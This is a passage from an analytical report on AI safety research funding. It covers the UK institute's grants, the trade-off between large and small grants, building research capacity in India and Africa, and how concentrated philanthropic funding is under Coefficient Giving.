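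The institute's Alignment Project divided £27 million among more than 60 outside projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The total equals about two fifths of the institute's annual budget, though OpenAI and other contributors supplied much of the money. The UK government said a separate £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research offered up to £200,000 per project.

The institute has to do some work itself. A developer that lends it an unreleased model is unlikely to lend the same model to 60 university groups. Ministers may also need an answer within days, which a grant-holder with teaching duties can't promise. An institute without its own experts would also struggle to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

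Outside grants bring in people who would never become civil servants, such as a mathematician with a permanent university post. The Alignment Project accepts applicants from fields ranging from computer science to cognitive science. Letting a grant end is also easier than closing an internal team, so a central body can try more ideas through grants.

In-house staff make outside grants more useful, but their time is limited. The AI Security Institute offers grant-holders help from its alignment team, whose members can discuss ideas and help shape projects. This leaves the team less time for its own experiments. If the institute doubled its grants without hiring anyone, each grant-holder would probably get less help.

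Relying on one institution also carries a political risk. In July 2026, a minister said the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. Its staff may gain influence by working closer to the prime minister, but a future prime minister could redirect them more easily. A university group with a signed grant is better protected, at least until the grant ends.

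The balance may now be moving towards in-house work. The institute says it is unlikely to run a programme like the Alignment Project in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but gives neither the number of years this covers nor the amount that will go to outsiders. The industry trade association techUK had asked for the extra money, and calls it "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

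Waiting for results from the first 60 projects before paying for another 60 would be reasonable. If the pause became permanent, though, the institute would have more money for testing models and less contact with researchers who might question how it tests them.

### A few large grants or many small ones

A funder that has decided how much to give universities must still choose between a few large grants and many small ones. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared funding and results for 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. They modeled a researcher's impact as I = aFᵇ, where F is the researcher's funding and a and b are estimated from the data. If b is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles its impact, so two half-size grants should achieve more in total than one large one.

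Most of the estimates of b were below 1. For the number of papers in ecology, b was 0.39, which means that researchers with twice the money published about 31% more papers. The highest main estimate was 1.14, for citations in chemistry. Its margin of error includes 1, the value at which splitting the money would make no difference.

Judging by citations, large grants did not produce more breakthroughs than the same money split into smaller grants. Two researchers with average grants together produced 20% more highly cited papers than one researcher with twice the average grant. The researcher with the larger grant could expect their best paper to get 58% more citations than the best paper of one colleague with an average grant, but 14% fewer than the most cited paper by either of two such colleagues.

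Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers, and those whose grants grew did not, on average, become more productive. Committees may give larger grants to people who would have done well anyway. If so, the comparison overstates the effect of money, and the case against very large grants is stronger.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which measured how grant size relates to scientific performance. In 17 of the 19, larger grants brought worse results, no clear gain, or gains that levelled off or shrank above a certain size. The other two found a benefit from larger grants but didn't test whether it shrank above a certain size. In South Africa, each additional paper from holders of well-funded research chairs cost 22 times as much as one from comparable researchers without a chair.

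The point at which returns shrink varies too much for a funder to copy a number from another field. Among American medical grants, one analysis in the review found only modest gains above about $250,000 to $300,000 and declining output above about $750,000. Another analysis, of mental health research, found that returns began to diminish at about $4.5 million. Most of the research comes from North America, much of it is about medicine, and it usually measures success by papers and citations. Those measures might miss useful safety work, such as a test that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model but is never cited.

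The Canadian grants paid for things like supplies, students and fieldwork, and went to people who already had university posts. An independent group may need grants for everything, including the director's salary and the rent, so it could fail on a sum that would be generous for a professor. Several papers in Aagaard and colleagues' review found that teams of about five to eight people were the most productive. If each person costs $200,000 a year, such a team needs $1 million to $1.6 million annually.

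For AI safety, this evidence suggests that a funder should ask a large, well-funded group what it would do with another million, and be suspicious if the answer is more of the same. The funder should also find out what other funders are giving. Aagaard and colleagues warn that funding can become concentrated unintentionally when funders use similar criteria and don't know about each other's decisions.

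### When a small grant achieves nothing

Some experiments can't be done on a small scale. If a study of chatbot users needs $300,000, three grants of $100,000 to three teams may produce three unfinished studies. Tests that need a lot of computing can have the same problem. The UK institute has warned that cheap tests may understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This conclusion suits the institute, which can afford expensive tests, but it is plausible because a model with more computing time can try more ways of breaking in. A test that stops too early could be worse than no test if people take the result as proof of safety.

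Shared equipment is another reason for a large grant. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples. A regional body may also need a high minimum level of funding if it has to pay for administrators and equipment before research can start.

A hypothetical funder has $10 million to divide among a university group, an independent group, a public institute and a company team. A grant of less than $2 million is wasted because the recipient can't finish its work. Above that minimum, the funder scores how much good each additional $1 million would do. The company's scores already account for money it would have spent anyway.

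| Recipient | 1st million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Independent group | 12 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Public institute | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Company team | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The funder can choose the ten highest scores, which are all the scores of 7 or more. The university group and the public institute then get $3 million each, and the independent group and the company team get $2 million each, for a total of 85 points. The last million given to each recipient adds 7 or 8 points, and another million would add at most 6 to any of them, so moving money between them would lower the total.

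Now suppose the minimum doubles to $4 million, perhaps because newer models cost more to study. The old split would achieve nothing, because all four grants would be too small. The funder can now afford at most two recipients, and it has to compare whole grants instead of just the next million. The best choice is to give $5 million each to the university group and the public institute, which is worth 70 points. The independent group gets nothing, even though its first million has the highest score in the table. Its later millions are worth much less, so a grant of $4 million or more does less good there than at the university group or the public institute.

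A mistake about the minimum can do more damage than a mistake about the scores. Suppose the minimum is still $2 million, but the company would have paid for all of its team's work anyway. The company's true scores are then zero, and the original split is worth 70 points instead of 85. A funder that knew this could have given the company's $2 million to the independent group and the public institute, $1 million each, for a total of 82 points. The mistake about the scores therefore loses 12 points, whereas the wrong minimum wasted the whole budget. A funder can reduce the risk of getting the minimum wrong by asking applicants what they would do with half the money.

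The funder can also try to lower the minimum. Suppose a shared computing cluster costs $2 million and lowers the minimum from $4 million back to $2 million. The funder can then split the remaining $8 million equally among four groups, for a total of 71 points. That is only one point more than the best split without the cluster, but it funds four groups instead of two.

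## Building research capacity outside the main centres

In the budget examples above, every recipient is assumed to have researchers, an accountant and a legal right to accept the money already. In many countries a funder would have to help put some of these in place first. That usually costs more than another grant to a laboratory in California or London, so research in new places has to add something that the existing centres can't.

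### Where the research happens

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that nine of the ten institutions publishing the most AI safety articles are American, with Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford at the top. The tenth, Tsinghua University in Beijing, is in fifth place. Among highly cited articles alone, Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also make the top ten. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found Chinese organisations less prominent in safety than in other AI research. It counted work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias as safety, so it covers a wider field than the one most safety philanthropists fund.

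A count of grants by country would be more useful to a funder, but it would be hard to compile, partly because a fiscal host in one country can pay a researcher in another. Totals for individual funders give a rough idea. The Astralis Foundation supports groups in Europe and Asia. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving's total grew by more than five times what Astralis pledged or committed in the first eight months of the year. Some of Coefficient's money may also reach places outside the main centres, so the comparison shows only how small the funding specifically for those places is.

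### Reasons to spread research and reasons to concentrate it

The case for building research capacity in new places is strongest when findings depend on where a model is used. People use the same model differently in different places. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hausa, and testers who speak no Hausa won't notice. The case is weaker for research on a model's internal workings, which are the same everywhere, so a discovery about how it stores facts should hold in Nairobi as well as in San Francisco.

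India clearly needs local testing because its government is putting AI into public services. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government wants the models it subsidises to let citizens use those services in many languages. The government's programme has already put 20 AI tools into public institutions, and one of its new models supports more than 100 Indian and international languages, according to the Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). Yet Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, told a trade conference in October 2026 that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard set of test tasks, according to Ayush's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). He may have been exaggerating, but a government official at the same event counted only 13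 publicly backed safety projects in the country.

Medicine has the same problem. Africa has 25% of the world's disease burden but hosts 4% of its clinical trials, according to the Science for Africa Foundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2026). The foundation says that genetic, environmental and cultural differences make it hard to apply results from elsewhere to African patients.

Regulators also need people to consult. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reported that India's technology ministry had set up an expert committee to give technical and policy advice on AI. Its members will need local researchers who have tested the products and don't work for the companies selling them. Without such researchers, a government may copy foreign standards. The Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that, in that case, others will define AI safety for the developing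 world.

At least in India, enough people seem to be interested in doing safety research. One government call for safety projects drew more than 400 proposals, of which a committee chose five (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Many of the rest may have been weak, but if one in ten was good, the government turned away about 40 good proposals.

The main argument for concentrating research in a few centres is that good supervisors are scarce. By one rough estimate, 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. If a tenth of them could train others, there would be 60 possible mentors, and spreading them evenly over 20 countries would leave three in each. A beginner learns faster in a building with ten experienced colleagues than in a city with one. Computing power and early access to models are also concentrated in the main centres.

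Research on the inner workings of advanced models can stay near the companies and institutes with access to those models. Testing models in local languages, studying local users and advising local regulators are much harder from abroad. A country can therefore benefit from a small safety group without trying to build its own version of the UK's AI Security Institute.

### What a place needs before money helps

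Absorptive capacity is the people, administration and equipment a place needs before more money yields more research. Suppose a foundation gives a university $300,000 over two years to test health chatbots in three local languages. The university has good computer scientists, but nobody there has done safety research.

The first need is a senior supervisor. A capable student can run a published test without much help, but it takes experience to notice when the test is measuring the quality of the translation instead of the safety of the advice. Research-training programmes often pay for students without changing their universities. *Eliciting initial programme theories for a health research capacity strengthening initiative* (Mutua, Harding and colleagues, 2025) notes that most such programmes in health support individuals through scholarships, courses and mentoring. These are easier to run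 than institutional reforms but have less effect.

Supervisors and students also need stable posts. A two-year grant would usually end before a doctoral student finishes the thesis. If the university then has no job to offer, the student may leave for a company abroad and take most of the project's expertise with them. A full teaching load can leave even a permanent lecturer no time for research, including when a grant covers the costs.

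Researchers outside the main centres also need computing power and access to models. Testing a chatbot through its public interface is cheap, but retraining an open model or running thousands of long tests is not. A company can also change or withdraw a model halfway through a study. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers one remedy by giving grant-holders office space and computing as well as money. The institute has sites in San Francisco and Berlin and is opening one in Cape Town.

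Research institutions also need people to administer grants. DELTAS, a large programme that trains health researchers in Africa, has paid the salaries of more than 200 non-research staff, and 13 of its institutions have earned a certificate in financial grant practice. The Science for Africa Foundation's *Research funders have no excuse to shun volatile countries* describes holding grant money centrally for a group of projects, and mentions West African countries where research funding has to arrive in euros. Scientists without an office to handle such requirements will spend part of the grant period on banking.

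A grant with a low overhead rate can leave a university worse off, even if the rate looks like good value to the donor. If administering the chatbot study costs $60,000 and the foundation allows $30,000, the university has to find the other $30,000, perhaps by cutting the finance office that the next grant will need. The Science for Africa Foundation's *Annual Letter 2026* (2026) promotes a tool to help institutions recover these indirect costs.

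Laws on foreign funding can stop a project before it starts. In India, for example, a non-profit needs government registration or permission before it can accept foreign donations. A donor can sometimes avoid such rules by paying a university or company instead, but that changes who controls the work.

Finally, somebody local has to use the results. If the health ministry has agreed to consult the study before buying a chatbot, a bad result can prevent the purchase. Otherwise the researchers may publish a sound paper while clinics keep using the faulty product.

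More money for one of these needs can't fully make up for the lack of another. A simple way to write this is:

R = min(S, P, C, A)

The number of projects a university can run well depends on whichever is scarcest among its supervisors, posts, computing and administrators. If it has enough supervisors for two projects, posts for six, computing for ten and administrators for four, it can run two projects, and a donor who doubles its computing adds nothing. Hiring a supervisor who can guide three more projects raises the total to four, at which point administration becomes the limit. Real universities are more flexible, since a supervisor can do some paperwork, but these limits explain why the same grant can achieve a lot at one university and almost nothing at another.

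### National institutes

A government can avoid some of these gaps by building on existing institutions. India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 with what it calls a hub-and-spoke model (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). The central institute sets the work, and universities, companies and other partners carry it out. In its call for partners, IndiaAI, the government programme behind the institute, asks each one to set up a dedicated "cell". The institute then gives each cell tasks that suit its expertise.

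It is unclear whether the institute has been fully set up. IndiaAI's call said that it "has been established", and in March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. But in October 2026, Ayush reported, the programme's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that more safety projects would follow the institute's "formal constitution". So the government has safety projects and a plan for the partners, but apparently no fully constituted institute 20 months after announcing it. The cells can't do much as a network until the institute can assign them work.

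Safety is also a small part of the IndiaAI Mission, which has spent far less than planned. The programme has ₹10,372 crore for five years (a crore is ten million), with 44% for computing and 19% for new Indian models, based on Financial Express figures. The government first budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26 and later cut its estimate to ₹800 crore, according to the Takshashila Institution. Together with the ₹19 crore spent the year before and the ₹1,000 crore budgeted for 2026–27, that is about 18% of the five-year total in three years. Most of the computing subsidies have gone to companies and universities building generative models, and the institution finds that little money is going to the programme's other parts.

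Other governments have also relied on existing institutions. When Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024, it set aside C$50 million over five years and put CIFAR, a research organisation that works through universities, in charge of an academic programme. Canada also contributes to the UK's Alignment Project. In 2024, Singapore made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its national institute. A centre inside a university already has a payroll, a finance office and access to students, so it can spend more of its first year's budget on research.

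AI research programmes for poorer countries tend to cover much more than safety. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry, for example, jointly fund AI for Development, which supports many kinds of AI research. The Science for Africa Foundation has called for proposals on AI in global health from up to 17 grantees. Some of them may study whether a diagnostic model is safe for African patients, but few are likely to study whether advanced models deceive their developers. Counting such programmes as AI safety funding would overstate how much these regions receive for it.

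### The African Academy of Sciences

Health research in Africa offers a much longer record of what happens when foreign donors hand control to a regional body. In 2015, the African Academy of Sciences in Nairobi and the African Union's development agency created a grant-making arm, the Alliance for Accelerating Excellence in Science in Africa (AESA). Its backers were the British medical charity Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the British aid ministry. In 2016, Wellcome handed AESA two large programmes, DELTAS and one on genetics. The $100 million first phase of DELTAS supported 11 groups of researchers at 54 institutions in 24 countries, according to the Science for Africa Foundation's *DELTAS Africa*.

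AESA soon outgrew the academy that ran it. According to *Major research on hold in African Academy of Sciences crisis* (Nakweya, 2022), AESA's budget was bigger than the academy's endowment fund, and a former employee said it was becoming "an organisation within an organisation". The academy's council was formally in charge, but donors paid for most of the staff's work. The former employee said the council kept accusing senior managers of making decisions without consulting it, especially about their own pay.

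The council hired Deloitte to examine the academy's records. Deloitte found that some senior managers had received raises of up to 38% in 2018, although the council's limit was 5%, and that in other years some had signed their own raise letters. A second audit, by a law firm, identified a potential instance of fraud. The academy had suspended its executive director, Nelson Torto, in July 2020. Research Professional News' *New Africa-based home sought for programmes to minimise disruption* reports that he strongly denied the allegations.

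Wellcome, Gates and other funders ended their support on 31 July 2021. The academy then made nearly half its staff redundant. According to a staff letter from the previous year, it had 67 employees, who managed more than $250 million in grants, though Nakweya gives a figure of about 100 employees. Wellcome hired the accounting firm PwC Kenya to handle its grants temporarily and said researchers shouldn't need to change their plans.

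CARTA, a programme that trains doctoral students in public health, had won a grant from the second phase of DELTAS. The money was due in January 2021, months before the donors left, but still hadn't arrived in August 2022. As a result, CARTA couldn't admit 25 new doctoral fellows, who had nothing to do with the managers' salaries, and it delayed taking on postdoctoral researchers.

The donors kept the programmes in Nairobi but moved them to a new body, the Science for Africa Foundation. Wellcome promised it more than £6.5 million in core funding over five years, which the foundation could use to build up its own operations. Many of the academy's former managers took the same jobs there. Their knowledge of the programmes probably made the transfer faster, and their hiring isn't evidence of misconduct by any of them. The foundation did not answer when Nakweya asked how it would avoid a repeat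 of the academy's troubles.

Its record since then is encouraging. The second phase of DELTAS received $70 million from Wellcome and the British foreign ministry, according to Wellcome's *Grants awarded*. It supports 14 research groups, each led by an established African institution with partners in other countries. The Science for Africa Foundation counts 795 trainees in its 2023–24 figures, 477 of them directly funded. Researchers in the programme have also won $17 million from other sources since 2023. Although the programme is meant to spread research, it has created centres of its own, with half of the lead institutions in South Africa or Kenya.

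The foundation remains dependent on foreign donors. Its income in 2024 was $29.7 million, 95% of which it could spend only on purposes agreed with the donor. It held $16.1 million in cash at the end of the year, but its liabilities included $14.4 million of income it had received and not yet earned. Its general reserve of $1.7 million would have covered about ten weeks of staff, administration and governance costs, which came to $8.8 million that year.

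Local control in this arrangement means Africans run the selection, supervise the projects and decide how to support the institutions. This is a real gain. *African-led health research and capacity building* argues that Africans are often best placed to identify the most pressing local problems, but accepts that outside support remains essential. However, Wellcome and the British government can still decide, without any African institution's consent, whether there will be a third phase. In 2021 the threat of withdrawal was also the strongest check on how the academy was run. A donor that gave up this power completely would have had no way to protect its grants from bad management.

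Money from African governments would reduce dependence on foreign funders, but there is little of it so far. The foundation's Grand Challenges Africa programme has raised $60 million for innovative projects, while African countries with their own versions of the programme have committed $4 million to their scientists. Foreign support is becoming less reliable. The Times Higher Education's *Pan-African collaboration needed as global funding sources drop* (2026) reports that governments around the world are moving money to domestic priorities. A provost at the University of Ghana says of external donors that "when their priorities shift, our progress stalls", according to the university's *Scientists at WACCBIP Conference Urge African Governments to Fund Local Research*.

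African science leaders disagree about the remedy. Sharon Fonn, CARTA's co-director, told Nakweya that donors should fund institutions directly, because universities never learn to manage money that an intermediary manages for them. Himla Soodyall, who heads South Africa's science academy, thought national academies were better placed to handle large grants than continental ones, which have to work with members and staff under many sets of rules. Both views count against creating one large regional body for AI safety. A funder that knows little about local institutions may still need an intermediary at first, but could plan to fund the stronger universities directly later.

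### The middle-powers call

In 2026, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make advanced AI safe. Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites researchers, writers, builders and meeting organisers to apply by 23 October. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application should take less than an hour, and applicants should get a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

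The funders behind the call think AI systems that can automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, and that the first will almost certainly come from the US or China. They think progress could then speed up so much that everyone else loses influence. They also believe AI is more likely to be safe if more democratic countries shape it, and that these countries have something to bargain with, such as their place in the chip supply chain. They want projects that help governments recognise the stakes, build leverage, use it to make AI safer, and help the great powers coordinate.

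The call names the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with blocs such as the EU. The list is not exhaustive, but it includes no country in Africa or Latin America and omits India. Most of the named countries already have strong universities, so the call will do little for places with low absorptive capacity.

The call may also pull researchers away from questions that their own governments consider more urgent. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, 2026) reports that India's AI summit in February 2026 put access, inclusion and social good ahead of the extreme risks that dominated the first summit in Britain. An Indian group that studies errors in farming advice would have to recast its work as a contribution to national leverage over advanced AI, or look for money elsewhere. If many groups recast their work this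 way, the call would shift the research agenda.

The two agendas overlap. Shrivastava, the Indian official, said that India and other countries should take part in the talks that shape AI rules, instead of leaving them to the US and China. That is close to what Astralis and Macroscopic want, though India isn't on their list. A middle-power government might also neglect a risk because its voters don't yet care about it, and a foundation can fund work on that risk years before a ministry would.

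So the call serves the agenda of its funders first, and that of middle-power governments where the two agree. The funders are open about their assumptions, and $10 million is too little to redirect research in ten rich countries. But the same sum could dominate the field in a country with two safety groups and no public funding. That risk would be smaller if researchers from the country helped choose the topics, and if applicants could get money to test the funders' assumptions as well as build on them.

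### Which conditions the evidence supports

The African record shows that an intermediary's failure can stop research at institutions that had no part in the dispute. Naming a temporary manager after a crisis begins is not enough, since CARTA still didn't get its money in time after PwC Kenya was appointed. The record also shows that a regional body can run a large programme and train hundreds of people when donors pay for administrators as well as scientists, but not how many of those people would have found training anyway.

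*How to improve research capacity strengthening efforts* examined how four of the first-phase DELTAS groups measured their progress. The groups used only numerical indicators of outputs and outcomes, and said that more information would have helped them judge what had worked. A count of graduates, for example, doesn't show whether mentoring affected their careers.

Several other conditions may also matter. Mutua and colleagues reviewed papers on 26 programmes at African universities and interviewed four people from the team that designed DELTAS. They stress long-term funding, support from university leaders, protected research time and fair partnerships. They present their explanations as theories for later testing, and 13 of their 32 papers were commentaries. AI safety groups in new places may also need guaranteed access to models and a local regulator who will use their findings, but this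 is unproven. AI research needs fewer laboratories than medicine, which should make it easier to start, but it may be harder to sustain because a company abroad can hire a good programmer without asking them to move.

A cautious funder could begin with one university that already has a capable finance office and pay a senior researcher for five years before paying for many students. The grant agreement should specify who will pay the students if the intermediary collapses. If donors and the academy had agreed on this in 2016, CARTA might have been able to admit its 25 fellows.

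## What happens when one philanthropic funder dominates

Most philanthropic money for AI safety passes through Coefficient Giving, and most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. If they stopped giving, the field would have few other sources of funding. By contrast, donors who lost confidence in the African Academy of Sciences moved their programmes to a new organisation and kept funding them.

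Coefficient grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so it relies on Coefficient to find and investigate grants. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given to all causes, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient grant staff on AI-focused teams.

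### Measuring how concentrated the money is

Coefficient gave about 72% of the 2025 total in Manifund's table of AI safety funders, or 69% using Coefficient's own, narrower figure of $351 million. Both shares are rough and cover only philanthropy. The expected share for 2026 is about 54%, mainly because Manifund expects much more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from donors whom Longview advises.

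Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of everyone's percentage share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each funder's percentage share. It is 10,000 when one funder provides all the money. If four funders gave $60 million, $20 million, $10 million and $10 million, their shares would be 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, and the index would be 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200. With four equal funders, it would be 2,500. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

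Now a fifth funder arrives with $25 million. The effect depends on who chooses its grants.

| | Before | Newcomer chooses for itself | Newcomer follows the largest funder's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest funder's adviser | 60% | 48% | 68% |
| Second funder | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| Third funder | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Fourth funder | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Newcomer | – | 20% | – |
| Index | 4,200 | 3,088 | 5,008 |

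Someone who counted donors would get 3,088 in both cases and miss the difference.

Manifund's figures give an index of about 5,400 for 2025 and 3,300 for 2026. If the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation goes to something other than AI safety, the 2026 index rises to about 4,200.

Funding is probably more concentrated than these numbers show. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. Moskovitz also pays for nearly half of SFF's 2026 main round, and Lightcone Commons announced that he would put about $5 million into its first round. The people who judge applications overlap too. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares have both made recommendations for SFF and now evaluate projects for Lightcone Commons. Schmidt Sciences has its own money, but the advisory board of its AI safety programme includes Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy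 at Coefficient until 2025.

The index also hides differences between subjects. A funder with 5% of the field's money may be the only one that pays for a particular kind of theory.

### Gatekeeping

Suppose one foundation has $40 million a year and its staff think mathematical theory is useless, so theorists get nothing. If the same $40 million were split equally among four foundations and one of them liked theory, theorists could get up to $10 million.

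In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several smaller areas, including research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and much of the rationalist community, which did a lot of the early thinking about AI risk on its forum, LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum, survived by raising money elsewhere, including from Manifund's regrantors. So a group could survive without the dominant funder, at least if it was well known and had many friends.

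Others have had to wait for donors who may never come. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed a $1 million funding gap at Non-trivial, which does outreach to high-school students. The post said new donors, such as the Navigation Fund, would probably cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. The fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund, the money does not seem to have materialised.

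Coefficient Giving has itself provided evidence that good projects go unfunded. In 2025 it told prospective donors that it could typically recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures was spending on AI safety. Coefficient made this estimate itself and was using it to seek donations. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Good Ventures was passing over some projects that were more cost-effective than some it funded.

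PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has complained about not being funded. Some critics suspect that the field's main funders are too close to AI companies. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that such ties may limit funding for work that industry leaders would find too hostile. Coefficient's former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, and Good Ventures reportedly held a stake in the company.

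The reason for the refusal is much less certain. Coefficient's staff may think that street protests don't work, and they also turn down many proposals they consider good. To support the suspicion, someone would have to show that groups hostile to AI companies fare worse than equally promising groups that aren't. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Proposals that fit the funder

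Applicants tailor their proposals to a dominant funder's preferences before it reviews any of them. A researcher with two equally good ideas will usually submit the one more likely to be funded, and may never write up the other. The funder then receives many proposals on its favourite topics and could mistake this for agreement with its priorities.

Coefficient Giving is open about what it wants to fund. Its Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, lists AI safety organisations that it would like someone to start, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Its grant-makers also ask existing groups for bigger plans. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, responded to such a request. According to Coefficient, Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and received $68 million for three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four. The bigger plan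 may well be better, but it partly reflects what Coefficient wanted.

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, made a related complaint about the same funder in 2019. She wrote that its money was drawing much of her field's experienced research capacity towards global biological catastrophes, which she considered among the least likely risks, and she worried that the change might be irreversible.

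Supporters can reply that new money for one risk doesn't take money from the others, and that an unlikely catastrophe can deserve attention if it would be bad enough. The first reply doesn't fully answer Lentzos, because an experienced scientist who takes a grant for one project has less time for another. Lentzos knew the field from the inside, but she didn't count how many people had changed subjects in her article. Comparing researchers' topics before and after their grants could test her claim. Coefficient's biosecurity grants have grown from $30 million in 2024 to over $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

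*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines the habits by which the AI safety community decides what counts as knowledge. It describes how web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions reinforce each other and all draw on ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. A newcomer might learn about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from the same circle, and then apply for money from a funder with the same outlook.

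The study is good evidence that a shared culture exists, but it can't show that the money produced it, and some of the history suggests otherwise. Campos and Schiff trace many of the field's central ideas to MIRI and an Oxford institute, which were both working more than a decade before Coefficient's grants. But they also describe influence shifting, from about 2015, towards people who thought AI would improve gradually and that the technical problems were easier to solve. Karnofsky was one of them, and he had a large grant budget. Coefficient probably didn't create the belief that AI is dangerous, but it helped decide which people who held it could hire staff.

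### Shared errors

If each funder has a 30% chance of missing an important topic, a field with one funder has a 30% chance of leaving that topic unfunded. With four funders who judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If all four follow the same adviser, the chance goes back up to 30%.

Coefficient made an error of this kind with technical safety research. As AI models improved, researchers could run more useful safety experiments on them, so funding for this work became more valuable, but Coefficient was slow to act. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, acknowledged the error in the annual review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), and Coefficient has repeated the admission since. It later wrote that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund run by about one full-time person, had been paying for some of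 the work in the meantime.

That fund has raised more than $30 million since 2023, too little to make up for a mistake by Coefficient. When Coefficient did expand, it more than tripled its technical safety grants in one year, making over 200 of them. The increase suggests a lot of good work had gone unfunded, though some applicants may have just entered the field.

In his 2025 letter, Berger says he was at first sceptical that AI risk mattered as much as his colleagues thought, and that people who expected very powerful AI soon had predicted events much better than he had. Coefficient now expects such AI sooner and is spending faster. One team plans specifically for that case, while the others hedge across several timelines, which should limit the damage if the new expectation is also wrong.

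Some possible errors are still disputed, including Coefficient's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up dangerous technology. Campos and Schiff also set out the defence that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have given safety concerns more influence at OpenAI. Neither side can test what would have happened without the grant.

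This lack of feedback makes concentration riskier in AI safety than in a field like malaria prevention, where a charity can count deaths. AI safety grant-makers have to rely on indirect signs of success, and Campos and Schiff point out that these signs depend on the same strategic views that guided the grants. A mistaken funder could therefore believe for years that its grants were working.

### Sudden withdrawal

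The clearest case of sudden withdrawal involved a different donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. They hoped to give at least $100 million in the first year, some of it to AI safety. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

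Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because of those promises. Others had received their money but might have to give it back. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, said it would return $1.25 million. Coefficient invited affected grantees to apply to it for help, but paused most of its new grants in this area while it worked out what it could still afford.

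FTX's collapse shows that grantees need more than one possible funder, and that a second funder can reduce the harm when the first one fails. FTX collapsed because of fraud, so its failure doesn't show that Good Ventures is likely to fail in the same way. But an honest donor can still change its mind or lose a large sum on the stock market, and no organisation is big enough to support Coefficient's grantees as Coefficient supported some of FTX's.

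The Long-Term Future Fund, which had given $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, closed in August 2026 with much less disruption. It passed its live applications and most of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons. Nobody could similarly take over the funding of Resolution, a new alignment research organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million in 2026. Only two other funders in Manifund's table, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, expect to give more than that in total to AI safety this year.

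### Influence in Washington

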